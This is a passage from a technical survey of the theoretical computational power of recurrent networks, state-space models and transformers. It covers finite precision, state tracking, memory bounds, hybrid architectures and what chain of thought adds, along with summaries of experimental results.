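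Each number is a fraction in base 4, with the top of the stack as its first digit. The digit 1 stands for a stored 0, the digit 3 stands for a stored 1, and an empty stack is 0. To push a bit, the network divides the number by four and adds 1/4 or 3/4. To pop a bit, it multiplies by four and subtracts 1 or 3. Pushing a 1 and then a 0, and popping both, looks like this:

| Operation | Calculation | Result | In base 4 |
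|---|---|---|---|
| push 1 | 0/4 + 3/4 | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| push 0 | 0.75/4 + 1/4 | 0.4375 | 0.13 |
| pop 0 | 4 × 0.4375 − 1 | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| pop 1 | 4 × 0.75 − 3 | 0 | 0 |

A unit finds the top bit by multiplying the number by 4, subtracting 2 and clipping the result. For 0.4375 this gives −0.25, which is clipped to 0, and for 0.75 it gives 1. This works because the encoding never uses the digits 0 and 2, so a stack with a 0 on top is always below 0.5 and a stack with a 1 on top is always at least 0.75.

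Each bit on the stack takes up two binary digits, so rounding soon corrupts the stack. In bfloat16, which has eight significant binary digits, pushing four zeros gives 85/256. A fifth zero should give 341/1,024, but that lies exactly halfway between two representable numbers and rounds back to 85/256, so the network can recover only four of the five zeros. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) puts the limit for 32-bit numbers at roughly 15 zeros. Under standard rounding the limit is 12, because the thirteenth push leaves the number unchanged.

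Siegelmann and Sontag point out that a network whose units can output only 0 or 1 is a finite-state machine. They also report that with arbitrary real numbers as weights, their networks could compute functions that no Turing machine can, which is a good reason not to model a physical device as having unlimited precision. Their network may also keep computing for any number of steps after the input ends, whereas a recurrent language model normally takes one step per token.

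### Counting in LSTMs and GRUs

Weiss and colleagues asked what remains of this power when precision is finite and the network takes one step per symbol. They compared two popular recurrent designs, the LSTM and the GRU, which most practitioners regarded as near equivalents. An LSTM computes each entry of its memory as

new value = *f* × old value + *i* × candidate

where *f* and *i* are gates between 0 and 1 and the candidate is between −1 and 1. With both gates at 1, the entry can go up by one at every a and down by one at every b. In a GRU, one gate *z* does the work of both *f* and *i*, and the new value is *z* × old value + (1 − *z*) × candidate. A second gate affects only the candidate, which also stays between −1 and 1. The new value is therefore a weighted average that can never leave that range, and the GRU has no simple way to keep a count.

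They trained small networks of both kinds to recognise runs of a's followed by equally many b's, with up to 100 of each. The LSTM was right up to 256 of each. The GRU accepted strings with one b too many when there were more than 38 a's, well within its training range. The LSTM's count drifted too, because its gates never closed or opened completely. It might add 0.99 for an a and subtract 0.98 for a b.

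*Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (Merrill, 2019) classifies recurrent networks by counting the values their memory can take when the weights become extremely large, which forces every gate fully open or fully shut. Under this assumption, a simple recurrent network with *k* units has at most 2^*k* configurations, however long the input is. Simple recurrent networks and GRUs both recognise exactly the regular languages. After *n* symbols, each entry in an LSTM's memory can hold any whole number from −*n* to *n*, so an LSTM can do more than a finite-state machine.

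An LSTM cannot check whether the second half of a long string is the mirror image of the first, because it would need a different configuration for each possible first half. After 100 binary symbols, an LSTM with ten memory entries has at most about 10^26 configurations, counting its output gates, but there are about 10^30 possible first halves.

These results seem to conflict with *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (Korsky and Berwick, 2019). It proves that GRUs and networks with the ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero, are exactly as powerful as finite-state machines at finite precision. Weiss and colleagues found that ReLU networks can count, but the two papers use "finite precision" differently. A counter that can reach *n* needs about log₂ *n* bits, so unlimited counting requires precision that grows slowly with the length of the input. A 32-bit floating-point counter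 stops at 16,777,216, and with any fixed number of bits the LSTM is also a finite-state machine.

### Chain of thought with nowhere to keep it

A recurrent model can take extra steps by writing intermediate tokens. In *On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Nowak, Svete and colleagues (2024) prove that even with these steps, a simple recurrent model with constant precision is equivalent to a probabilistic finite-state machine, which chooses its transitions at random. The model reads each token it has written only once, at the next step, and afterwards keeps only what fits in its state. A transformer can attend to its intermediate tokens again as long as they are in the context window.

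The notes do expand what a fixed-memory model can generate. Suppose a source picks one of two coins at random, where one lands heads 60% of the time and the other 40%, and reports only the flips. To give the next flip the right probability from the flips alone, a model has to track the number of heads minus the number of tails, which can be any whole number. A model with chain of thought can instead write "coin A" or "coin B" at random first and then simulate flips of that coin. Once a filter deletes the note, the remaining sequences of flips have exactly the right probabilities. Nowak and colleagues show that with such notes a constant-precision recurrent model can imitate every probabilistic finite-state machine, while without them it can imitate only those whose state is determined by the visible text.

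Their recurrent models are as powerful as a Turing machine only if precision grows in proportion to the length of the computation, because the models store a stack in the digits of a number, as Siegelmann and Sontag's did.

### Updates that computers can merge

LSTMs and GRUs are slow to train on long texts, because step 1,000 cannot begin until step 999 has finished. State-space models such as S4 and Mamba, and linear recurrent networks more generally, avoid this with a simpler update:

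*h*ₜ = *A*ₜ*h*ₜ₋₁ + *B*ₜ*x*ₜ

Here *x*ₜ is the vector for the current token, *h*ₜ is the state, and *A*ₜ and *B*ₜ are matrices. The update only multiplies and adds, so a computer can merge two consecutive updates before computing the state they apply to. For example, if the state is one number, "halve it and add 1" followed by "halve it and add 3" is the same as "divide it by 4 and add 3.5". The computer can merge neighbouring updates in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, so a million updates take about 20 rounds. An LSTM also applies a nonlinear squashing function to its state at each step, so its updates do not combine into another update of the same simple form.

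State-space models such as S4 and Mamba are limited in state tracking, which means keeping a running record of a situation that changes with each symbol. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) prove that both models stay within TC0, like transformers, even if precision grows with the logarithm of the input length. S4 uses the same matrix *A* for every token. Mamba's matrix depends on the token but is diagonal, so each number in the state is multiplied by its own factor. In both cases, constant-depth circuits can compute the combined effect of many updates.

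The order in which such factors are multiplied doesn't change their product, but order does matter when someone shuffles cups. Swapping the first two of three cups and then the last two turns ABC into BCA, while reversing the order of the swaps gives CAB. If TC0 is as limited as most theorists believe, S4 and Mamba cannot track rearrangements of five objects over texts of every length. Merrill and colleagues show that following a chess game is just as hard when the notation gives only each move's starting and ending squares. They found a sequence of 12 moves that exchanges two pieces and returns every other piece to its original square.

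In their experiments, models had to give the running result of a series of rearrangements of five objects. A simple recurrent network needed only one layer for every sequence length tested, while transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences got longer. These three also needed more layers on an easier problem that TC0 circuits can solve, so the theorem does not fully explain the need for extra layers. Either these networks cannot express a solution to the easier problem with a fixed number of layers, or training does not find it.

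### Negative factors and swaps

Parity needs just two states, and one number is enough to store them. In Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, the number starts at 0, stays the same at every 0 in the input, and changes at every 1 according to

*h* → −*h* + 1

This changes 0 to 1 and 1 to 0. On the input 1011, the number goes to 1, stays there, returns to 0 and ends at 1, which means the input has an odd number of 1s.

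Most linear recurrent networks of the time could not learn this rule because their designs allowed only factors between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.5, a run of 1s gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2. In bfloat16 the number reaches 2 at the ninth 1 and stays there, so it is the same for odd and even runs from then on. More generally, a matrix's eigenvalues are the factors by which it stretches vectors in certain directions. Grazzi and colleagues prove that a finite-precision linear recurrent network cannot compute parity at every length if none of its matrices' eigenvalues is ever negative or complex, however many layers it has.

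They fix this by letting the factors range from −1 to 1. After training on parity with strings of up to 40 symbols, the modified networks made no errors on strings of up to 256 symbols, while the original networks did no better than guessing.

The change helps DeltaNet more. DeltaNet is a linear recurrent network whose matrix is not diagonal. For each token, it computes a direction and subtracts β times the state's component in that direction. Suppose the state is (5, 3) and the direction measures the difference between the two numbers. With β = 1, the difference disappears and the state becomes (4, 4), which no longer shows which number was larger. With β = 2, the difference changes sign, so the numbers swap and the state becomes (3, 5). The original design limited β to at most 1, and the repaired one allows values up to 2.

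One such step per token can swap two objects, but a token may require rearranging all five, which takes up to four swaps. Grazzi and colleagues prove that networks that multiply several of these matrices together can recognise every regular language, and *DeltaProduct* (2025) bases an architecture on this idea.

Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, tested the repair, an extended range for β in DeltaNet, on ordinary next-token prediction. The texts were logs of Python sessions that shuffled five variables and occasionally printed one. Siems and colleagues compared the extended DeltaNet with the original DeltaNet and a transformer, each with 280 million weights. Only the extended DeltaNet learned the task and handled longer sessions than those in training. In one of its attention-like units, head 3 in layer 12, β was 2 for nearly every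 command. Accuracy collapsed when they restricted β in that head to the original range, but did not change when they did the same to any other head in the layer.

Real programs are harder to track. If a program swaps two variables only when a random number is below 0.5, the model has to maintain probabilities for both orders and correct them when the program prints something. The correction rules out some orders and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they again add up to one. A linear update cannot divide by its own state, so if every printout rules out half of the remaining probability, the stored numbers halve each time and round to zero in float16 after about 25 printouts. A nonlinear network can avoid this by rescaling them at each step. Siems and colleagues concede that better state tracking has so far brought only modest gains on practical tasks.

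*Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the practical effect of the remaining difference between linear and nonlinear networks. For texts of 64,000 to a million tokens, a computation of logarithmic depth takes on the order of 16 to 20 consecutive steps, and DeltaNet needs at most about three times as many. Nonlinear networks with logarithmic precision probably need 256 to 400 steps, the square of 16 to 20, but they can solve problems that linear networks probably cannot. On a test of whether two points in a graph are connected, only the nonlinear networks did well.

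That ranking holds only if precision grows with the input. With a fixed number of bits, every recurrent model is finite-state and can recognise at most the regular languages. The original Mamba cannot recognise all of these, since it fails on parity.

### How much text fits in the state

A model that reads *n* tokens and then has to reproduce them needs at least

*n* log₂ *V*

bits of state, where *V* is the size of the vocabulary. There are *V*^*n* possible texts, and if two of them left the model in the same state, it would give the same copy for both. With 100,000 possible tokens, each one takes 16.6 bits. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has 65,536 bits, so it can hold at most 3,945 arbitrary tokens. Ordinary prose is more predictable than arbitrary tokens, so a clever encoding could fit more of it.

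The bound also applies when the model has to reproduce only one token of the text. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) studies a task where a position number follows the text and the model must produce the token at that position. Because the position comes last, a recurrent network has to keep every token in its state. For a million binary symbols and 16-bit numbers, the state needs at least 62,500 entries. A one-layer transformer can look the token up among its stored keys and values, so it needs vectors whose length grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. On some other tasks the recurrent network has the advantage. For example, one of constant size can check parentheses nested up to a fixed depth, while a one-layer transformer has to grow in proportion to the input.

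Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, list how much memory different layers use in a model with 7 billion weights, at 16 bits per number:

| Type of layer | Memory after 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Attention, full set of keys and values | 512 MiB |
| Attention, keys and values shared between heads | 128 MiB |
| The same, for only the latest 4,096 tokens | 16 MiB |
| Gated DeltaNet (recurrent) | 1.05 MiB |

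The second kind of attention layer stores 4,096 bytes per token, so it uses more memory than the recurrent layer after 270 tokens. A token can be identified in just 16.6 bits, so by the counting bound, the recurrent layer's 1.05 MiB could hold about 530,000 arbitrary tokens.

It will not come close in practice because of how it stores them. Each of its 30 heads sums key-value pairs in a single matrix, and each key has 96 entries. At most 96 such keys can be fully independent. Beyond that number, retrieving one value also brings back traces of others. A recurrent model can therefore begin to lose information long before it runs out of bits, so weak recall at a few thousand tokens is not evidence that the model has reached the counting bound.

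### Hybrid models

Many developers now combine recurrent and attention layers. *Olmo Hybrid* lists Qwen 3.5, Kimi Linear and Nemotron-H as examples. The Olmo Hybrid model has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer. It also uses the extended range for β, which Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear do not. When a program moves a few pointers around and then fetches the list entry that one of them refers to, recurrent layers are good at tracking the pointers, and attention is good at fetching the entry. Merrill and colleagues prove that hybrids can solve some problems related to running code that neither type of layer can solve alone.

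They compared their model with Olmo 3, a transformer of about the same size with nearly the same training. These are the scores on RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts:

| Model | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 95.8 | 83.2 | 70.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, same method for extending the context | 92.8 | 90.0 | 76.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, position information removed | 92.2 | 88.4 | 85.0 |

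The hybrid model has less memory than Olmo 3 but recalls more at 64,000 tokens. Merrill and colleagues used recurrent layers to replace only the layers that attend to the latest 4,096 tokens, which make up three quarters of Olmo 3's layers. The comparison therefore shows that recurrent layers supplement full attention better than short-range attention does. It does not show that they can replace full attention, which both models have in the remaining quarter of their layers. Because of those layers, a hybrid's memory still grows with the text, and it is finite-state only in the way a transformer is.

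### Recurrent models with tools

In *To Infinity and Beyond*, Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025) keep the memory fixed and give the model tools instead. They prove that a fixed-memory model must fail on tasks whose answers keep getting longer, even with unlimited chain of thought. Once the model has read the question, its state determines what it can answer, and as the tasks grow there are eventually more correct answers than states. A single tool call doesn't help, because the result has to pass through the same state. With unlimited tool calls, the model can use outside storage as a tape and carry out any computation that a Turing machine can.

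For addition, their tool let the model place pointers in the text, move them one token at a time and read the tokens there. The model only had to keep track of the carry and its place in the procedure. Mamba and an LSTM, trained on examples with up to five digits, added 1,000-digit numbers without a mistake. In multiplication by a one-digit number, Mamba trained on 10 digits and was perfectly accurate at 1,000, while Pythia, a transformer, reached 79% accuracy at 20 digits. On the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the best of ten Mamba runs extended only from 8 disks in training to 12, with 49% accuracy.

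Without the tool, the models barely got beyond the lengths in their training data. The theorem can't explain this, since a 1,000-digit sum takes only about 3,300 bits. At these lengths, the tool supplied a procedure that repeats the same small step at every digit, and the training examples spelled out each step.

They also tested a task closer to an agent's work, fixing a planted bug by passing a variable through a chain of functions. They trained Mamba and Pythia, with 1.4 billion weights each, on about 100,000 repairs by each of three coding agents, in codebases of up to 16 functions. On small codebases, Pythia did better than Mamba when trained on the most realistic agent's repairs, fixing more than 90% of the bugs. On codebases larger than any in training, Mamba did better than Pythia if it had learned to run the code, fix a few files and run it again, but it failed if it had learned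 to print every file first and then write all the changes at once.

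## How far chain of thought lifts the limits

No fixed-precision transformer can compute parity for every input length in a single pass, but the task becomes easy if the model can write out intermediate results. On the input 1011, it writes "odd", "odd", "even", "odd". Each token depends only on the previous result and the next input symbol.

With chain of thought, each new token starts another pass through all the layers, so a 40-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens applies 40,000 layers in sequence. Each token also stores a result as a discrete symbol, so rounding errors from one pass don't carry over into the next.

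To use an earlier token, the model has to find it. The symbol that the parity model needs is always three tokens before the newest token when the input has four symbols, and 999 tokens before it when the input has 1,000. Much of the disagreement about chain of thought is over how one fixed model could keep finding tokens at a distance that grows with the input.

### How many tokens a task needs

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, classify problems by how many intermediate tokens a transformer may write for an input of length *n*:

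| Intermediate tokens | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC0 |
| about log *n* | only problems that need logarithmic memory |
| proportional to *n* | every regular language, and nothing beyond linear-space machines |
| any power of *n* | exactly the problems in P |

P is the class of problems a Turing machine can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the input length.

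For an input of a million symbols, a logarithmic number of tokens is about 20, and Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete task that so few tokens make possible. With one token per input symbol, the model can run any finite-state machine, including the 120-state machine that tracks the order of five objects, which a single pass probably cannot run. For an input of *n* symbols, about *n*² tokens are enough to determine whether a path connects two points in a network of one-way links.

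These results follow from the more general result that a transformer can simulate *t* steps of a Turing machine by writing *t* tokens. Each token records the new state, the symbol written and the direction of the move for one step. The tokens don't include a copy of the tape, so to find the symbol under the head, the model has to locate the last token that recorded a write to that cell.

The model gets the position of the Turing machine's head by averaging its moves so far, counting +1 for right and −1 for left. If the head is on cell 3 after 10 steps, the average is 3/10. If it is there again after 20 steps, the average is 3/20. To match the two, the model computes the vectors (3/10, 1/10) and (3/20, 1/20) and scales them to the same length. Both point in the direction (3, 1), so they become identical, and attention at the later step can find the earlier one.

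This method needs more precision as the tape gets longer. The directions (64, 1) and (65, 1) are so close that a 32-bit matching score is exactly 1 for both, so the model can't distinguish the two cells. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore let the number of bits grow with the logarithm of *n* + *t*. They also assume that the model can attend to everything it has read and written, so the window grows with the running time. Their transformer also differs from ordinary ones in a few details, such as averaging attention only over the tokens with the highest score.

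Li, Liu and colleagues, whose 2024 paper also contains the AC0 bound for single passes, keep the precision constant instead. Their transformer evaluates a Boolean circuit by writing one token per gate, and each gate's position vector indicates which earlier tokens are its inputs. A circuit with about *t* log *t* gates can reproduce *t* steps of a Turing machine, so a polynomial number of tokens again suffices for every problem in P. But the position vectors grow in length with log *t*, and the context window has to hold every gate. The vectors also encode the wiring of one circuit, so a different problem or a longer input needs new vectors.

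### A window as long as the tape

In both constructions the window grows with the running time. Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, proved that it only has to grow with the memory. For any non-decreasing function *s*(*n*) that is at least *n*,

WINDOW[*s*(*n*)] = SPACE[*s*(*n*)]

The left side is the class of yes-or-no problems that transformers can solve with a constant number of weights, constant precision, a window proportional to *s*(*n*), and no limit on how many tokens they write. The right side is the class that Turing machines can solve with a tape proportional to *s*(*n*).

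A model with a bounded context window can't compute more than a Turing machine with a tape of similar length, because the machine can store the current window on its tape and compute each new token in a similar amount of extra space.

For the other direction, Li and Wang use the window as a queue. Each token holds one tape symbol and a state of the simulated machine. The newest token provides the current state, and the oldest provides the symbol under the tape head. A position encoding adds 2 to the token at the far end of the window, 1 to the newest token and 0 to the rest, so a single attention head can pick out the oldest. The feed-forward network then looks up the machine's rule and produces the next token. The oldest token leaves the window as the new one enters, so the window always holds the whole tape, arranged in a cycle.

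If the machine moves right, the new token is the rewritten cell, and the next cell is already at the front. To move left, the machine has to cycle through the whole tape. It can do this by adding a placeholder, X, and then shifting every symbol back by one place. It reads each symbol, stores it in its state, and writes it one token later. When X reaches the front, the machine is holding the symbol to the left of the old head position.

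The table shows this for a machine that adds 1 to the binary number 01 on a three-cell tape, with E marking the end. In state Seek, the machine moves right until it reaches E, then turns back. In state Carry, it changes a 1 to 0 and continues left, or changes a 0 to 1 and stops.

| Token | Window, oldest first | State | Symbol held | New symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 1 E | Seek | none | 0 |
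| 2 | 1 E 0 | Seek | none | 1 |
| 3 | E 0 1 | Seek | none | X |
| 4 | 0 1 X | Carry | E | E |
| 5 | 1 X E | Carry | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | X E 0 | Carry | 1 | X |
| 7 | E 0 X | Carry | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 X 0 | Carry | E | E |
| 9 | X 0 E | Carry | 0 | 1 |

The last token is the first cell, and 0 and E follow it in the cycle, so the tape now reads 10E. Each move right took one token, and each move left took three, one for every cell.

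### The price in tokens

On a tape of a thousand cells, each move to the left takes a thousand tokens. A machine that runs for a million steps may therefore need about a billion tokens, which would take almost four months to generate at 100 tokens per second.

In a later paper, Li and Wang reduced this to about *s*(*n*)^*c* tokens per step, with

*c* = 6*k*/*K*

where *k* is the number of tapes and *K* is the number of attention heads per layer times the number of layers. One tape and *K* = 60 give *c* = 0.1. Since 1,000^0.1 is about 2, the million steps now take about two million tokens, constants aside.

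The improvement comes from using many queues of different lengths. Li and Wang split the tape at the tape head into two stacks, then spread each stack over several levels. This example has ten levels, each twice as long as the one before. Cells near the tape head are stored in the short queues, which cycle quickly, while distant cells, which the machine rarely needs, are stored in the long ones. Each attention head reads the front of one queue, so it always attends to a token the same distance back.

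The constants are large, however. Each of the ten levels adds to the bound, which reaches tens of millions of tokens. The vocabulary is a bigger problem, because every token must hold one symbol from each of the 60 queues. Even with three possible symbols per queue, that requires 3^60 tokens, or more than 10^28. This number doesn't depend on the length of the input, so the theorem is correct, but nobody could build a model with a vocabulary that large.

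Turing machines are also a poor basis for estimating how many steps a chain of thought needs. Li, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, point out that people normally design algorithms for a machine that can access any memory location directly. Comparing two halves of a string, each a thousand symbols long, takes two million moves on a single-tape Turing machine, nearly all of them spent moving back and forth between the halves. An ordinary program needs a few thousand operations. Attention can also fetch distant tokens directly, so token counts based on Turing machines may greatly overstate what a good chain of thought requires.

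### Low precision and summaries

In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) study a more realistic model that uses ordinary softmax attention and rounded numbers. In the construction they start from, nearly every internal value is −1, 0 or 1. Softmax and rounding shift these values slightly. After each attention layer, a feed-forward network moves any value within a quarter of −1, 0 or 1 back to that number, so the errors never build up.

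They also store a position as a row of separate bits instead of packing it into one number. Twenty vector entries can number a million positions this way, and each entry needs almost no precision. Layer count and vector length grow with the logarithm of the running time, while the number of bits of precision grows only with the logarithm of that logarithm. They calculate that bfloat16 is enough for windows of up to about 10^38 tokens. This supports Akhlaghpour's view that precision is a technicality, at least when a model can write intermediate steps, because a slightly larger model can compensate for low precision.

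In a second version, the model regularly writes a summary of the machine's state, head positions and tape contents, and continues from the summary alone. It writes about as many working tokens between summaries as a summary contains, because shorter intervals would waste tokens and longer ones would need a longer window. The window and the model's size depend on the memory used, not on the running time. Cui and colleagues' theorem that summarising systems recognise only regular languages still holds, since it concerns a fixed window.

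For a machine that takes a million steps on a thousand cells, the constructions compare as follows, ignoring constant factors:

| Construction | Window | Tokens written | What else grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | 1 million | 1 million | precision |
| Li, Liu and colleagues | 20 million | 20 million | vectors and the table of positions |
| Li and Wang, first | 1,000 | 1 billion | distances in the position encoding |
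| Li and Wang, later | 1,000 | 2 million | distances in the position encoding |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, with summaries | 1,000 | 1 million | layers, vectors and, very slowly, precision |

Brösamle and Eckstein also trained small transformers to imitate a program that solves Sudokus by trying digits and backtracking. Six-layer models learned this well when they could write a summary after every 512 tokens. Without summaries, six-layer models trained on solutions of up to 16,384 tokens performed poorly long before reaching that length. Using 32-bit numbers made almost no difference, but adding two layers solved the problem.

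The result for 32-bit numbers is good evidence that precision was not the obstacle. The result for extra layers is weaker evidence for the theory, because larger models tend to learn most things better.

They also trained a 12-layer model with summaries on Sudoku puzzles that the program could solve in at most 4,096 tokens. The model then solved 99.96% of 10,000 test puzzles and 92 of the 100 hardest, each of which takes between one million and nine million tokens. It could keep searching with a short window because the notes for a Sudoku search don't grow as the search gets longer.

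### Several steps per token

A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, use this to hide part of the chain of thought. Their construction starts from Li and Wang's queues but carries out *L* machine steps per token, one in each round of the loop, and writes only every *L*-th state as a token. For example, with a queue of seven symbols and three rounds, one pass performs steps 9, 10 and 11 and outputs only the result of step 11.

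The window and the number of tokens both shrink by a factor of *L*, but the memory does not, because the model stores separate keys and values for every round. With 10,000 cells and *L* = 100 rounds, the window covers about 100 positions, each with 100 sets of keys and values, for a total of about 10,000 sets. The number of consecutive rounds of computation also stays the same. The length of a visible chain of thought is therefore a poor measure of how much such a model has computed or stored.

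Zhou and Lu ran no experiments. They assume that the input is already in the stored keys and values when the model starts, arranged in the right rounds. They don't prove that a model could store it that way by reading a prompt, and their totals exclude the resources this would take.

### Why one fixed model still fails at arithmetic

Qiao and colleagues prove that no single fixed-precision transformer can do arithmetic on expressions of every length, even with unlimited chain of thought. This seems to conflict with the claim that constant-size transformers are Turing-complete, since a Turing-complete system should be able to do such arithmetic.

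Their theorem covers any task in which repeating part of the input always changes the answer. In 1+1+1+…, for example, each additional "+1" changes the sum. They consider rotary position encoding, a common method that uses angles to describe the distance between two tokens. When the angles have a fixed number of digits, they repeat after some number of positions, *C*. The model then cannot distinguish two copies of "+1" that are a suitable multiple of *C* positions apart.

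After enough copies, adding *C* more changes nothing. Either the copies' attention weights round to zero, or the formula's denominator overflows and all the weights become zero. The model therefore produces the same next token for both sums. The same argument applies to every later token, so two different sums get the same answer.

The model in this theorem has an unlimited window, so the theorem covers a case that the finite-state argument from counting windows does not. The model can store ever more tokens but can't distinguish most of them, like a 6502 processor with more memory than its 16-bit addresses can reach.

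Li and Wang avoid this by changing the position encoding as the window grows. In a window of 1,000 tokens, the encoding marks the token 999 places back, and in a window of 2,000, it marks the token 1,999 places back. They call the transformer constant-size because its learned weights stay the same, and they count the encoding as part of the architecture. Qiao and colleagues keep the encoding fixed, so both theorems are correct, but Li and Wang's applies to a scaling family of transformers that share learned weights, not to a fixed system.

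The part that changes is tiny, since 20 bits can specify any window length up to a million, but someone has to supply those bits. Li and Wang list this as an open problem because their encoding assumes that the amount of memory is known in advance. Nobody can know that amount for a task such as finding out whether a program halts.

Positional encoding may not be necessary. Li and Mao (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Positional Encoding*, prove that transformers with a sliding window are Turing-complete without it. Such a model doesn't receive the order of the tokens in its window, but changes in the window's contents as it slides reveal which token was oldest. For example, if the model adds a *b* and the window then has one fewer *a*, the oldest token, which just dropped out, must have been an *a*. Removing the encoding leaves one less thing that has to change with the length of the input,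 but the window still has to grow.

Qiao and colleagues' number format is less realistic than their position encoding. With three decimal places, it overflows at 1,000, while bfloat16, which has similar precision, reaches about 10^38. In real programs, sums are more likely to get stuck than to overflow. That probably doesn't help the model, because a stuck sum also stops changing when more copies are added.

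The lengths matter more in practice. With three decimal places, the proof may need about six billion copies of "+1" per layer to guarantee a mistake, so it doesn't rule out perfect arithmetic within a million-token window.

### Dilution with unlimited precision

Qiao and colleagues also consider transformers with unlimited precision. They prove that changing one token of the input, other than the last, changes the model's final scores by at most

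*C* (ln *n*)^(*L* − 1) / *n*

where *n* is the length of the text, *L* is the number of layers and *C* (now a different constant) depends only on the model. In a fixed model the attention scores can't exceed some maximum, so no single token can get more than a constant divided by *n* of the attention. Each further layer can spread the change to more positions, which adds a factor of ln *n*. With three layers, the fraction without *C* is about 0.05 for a thousand tokens and 0.0002 for a million.

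Qiao and colleagues conclude that no fixed transformer can do arithmetic at every length, even with perfect precision, if it must always score the correct token above the next best one by some minimum margin. Changing one digit of a sum changes the answer, however long the sum is. But in a long enough sum, one digit affects the scores too little to reverse a gap of that size, so the model must get some sums wrong.

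For current models this bound is too weak to matter. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash has 40 layers, and (ln *n*)^39 / *n* keeps rising until *n* is about 10^17 tokens and falls below 1 only after about 10^90. Qiao and colleagues construct transformers that come within a constant factor of the bound, but those transformers average over the whole text in every layer, and a model that has to find one digit would not do that.

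The minimum margin is a reasonable requirement for a program that samples tokens at random, but not for one that always takes the most probable token. For the second kind, Qiao and colleagues prove that a trained model has probability zero of doing arithmetic correctly at every length. Their proof needs two further assumptions. It assumes that training produces weights from a continuous range, whereas real weights have finitely many possible values. It also assumes that the number of acceptable ways to write the chain of thought is less than roughly the square root of the input length. For an input of 10,000 tokens, that limit is about 100, but two possible wordings for each of ten steps already give 1,024 ways.

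A probability of zero does not rule out specially designed weights. Brösamle and Eckstein credit Jiang and colleagues (2026) with the only proof they know of that a single softmax transformer can be Turing-complete. The construction needs precision proportional to the running time and exponentially many tokens.

Rounding can also prevent dilution. Zhou and Lu give the target token a score 256 higher than all the others. The exponential of −256 is too small for a 32-bit number and rounds to zero, so the target token gets all the attention, however many others there are. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that their results for unlimited precision don't carry over to models with finite precision, and every model in use has finite precision.

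They also tested three language models on expressions with up to 30 operators. In one setting, the model had to answer in a single response of at most 1,024 tokens. In the other, an agent repeatedly chose one operation, calculated it and wrote the result back into the expression. At 30 operators, the agent was more accurate by 18 to 35 percentage points. These expressions are far too short for either theorem to explain the difference. With GLM4.5-air, only 11 of the 352 errors in the single-response setting came from running out of tokens or using the wrong format. The other 341 were mathematical mistakes, and working in small steps with an outside record reduced these to 126.

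### Running time and memory

Li and Wang's theorem shows that a transformer whose window grows only polynomially can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory, if it can write enough tokens. One such problem is Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse. The positions of the boxes take little space to write down, but a solution may need exponentially many moves. If the transformer can write only a polynomial number of tokens, it can solve only problems in P, a class that most theorists believe is much smaller than PSPACE.

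Chain of thought removes the limit on running time but not the limit on memory. A single pass has a fixed number of consecutive steps, but a model can take as many as it needs by generating more tokens. Whatever it retains must still fit in the context window, or in the keys and values stored for that window. If a model cannot hold a record of a billion ID numbers, extra steps won't help unless it can read the list again.

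Developers limit running time in practice. Current models produce at most 64,000 to 128,000 tokens in one response, about a hundredth of what the hardest Sudokus needed. A program can exceed that limit by asking the model to continue, but the context window stays the same size.

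## Whether trained models reach what theory allows

A model with a million-token window has enough memory for most tasks people give it, and chain of thought lets it take many thousands of steps. But a mistake in any one of those steps can ruin the result. So the practical dispute is about whether a real model is limited first by its number of states or by its error rate.

### How errors compound

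Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability *p*, whatever happened before, and any wrong step makes the whole run fail. The probability of getting *n* steps right is *p*^*n*. Half of all runs have failed after

*n* = ln 2 / ln(1/*p*)

steps, which is 693 for *p* = 0.999. For the point where a tenth have failed, ln(1/0.9) replaces ln 2.

| Accuracy per step | Steps until a tenth of runs have failed | Steps until half have failed |
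|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 105 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 1,054 | 6,931 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws an optimistic conclusion from this formula, which people often cite as a reason for pessimism. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% looks like a tiny improvement on a test of single steps, but it lets a model complete tasks ten times as long.

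The formula unrealistically assumes that errors are independent and never corrected. If half of all runs have an accuracy of 99.99% per step and the other half 99%, the average starts at about 99.5%, and the formula predicts that half the runs will have failed after about 140 steps. Reaching that point takes about 340 steps, because few of the more reliable runs fail that early.

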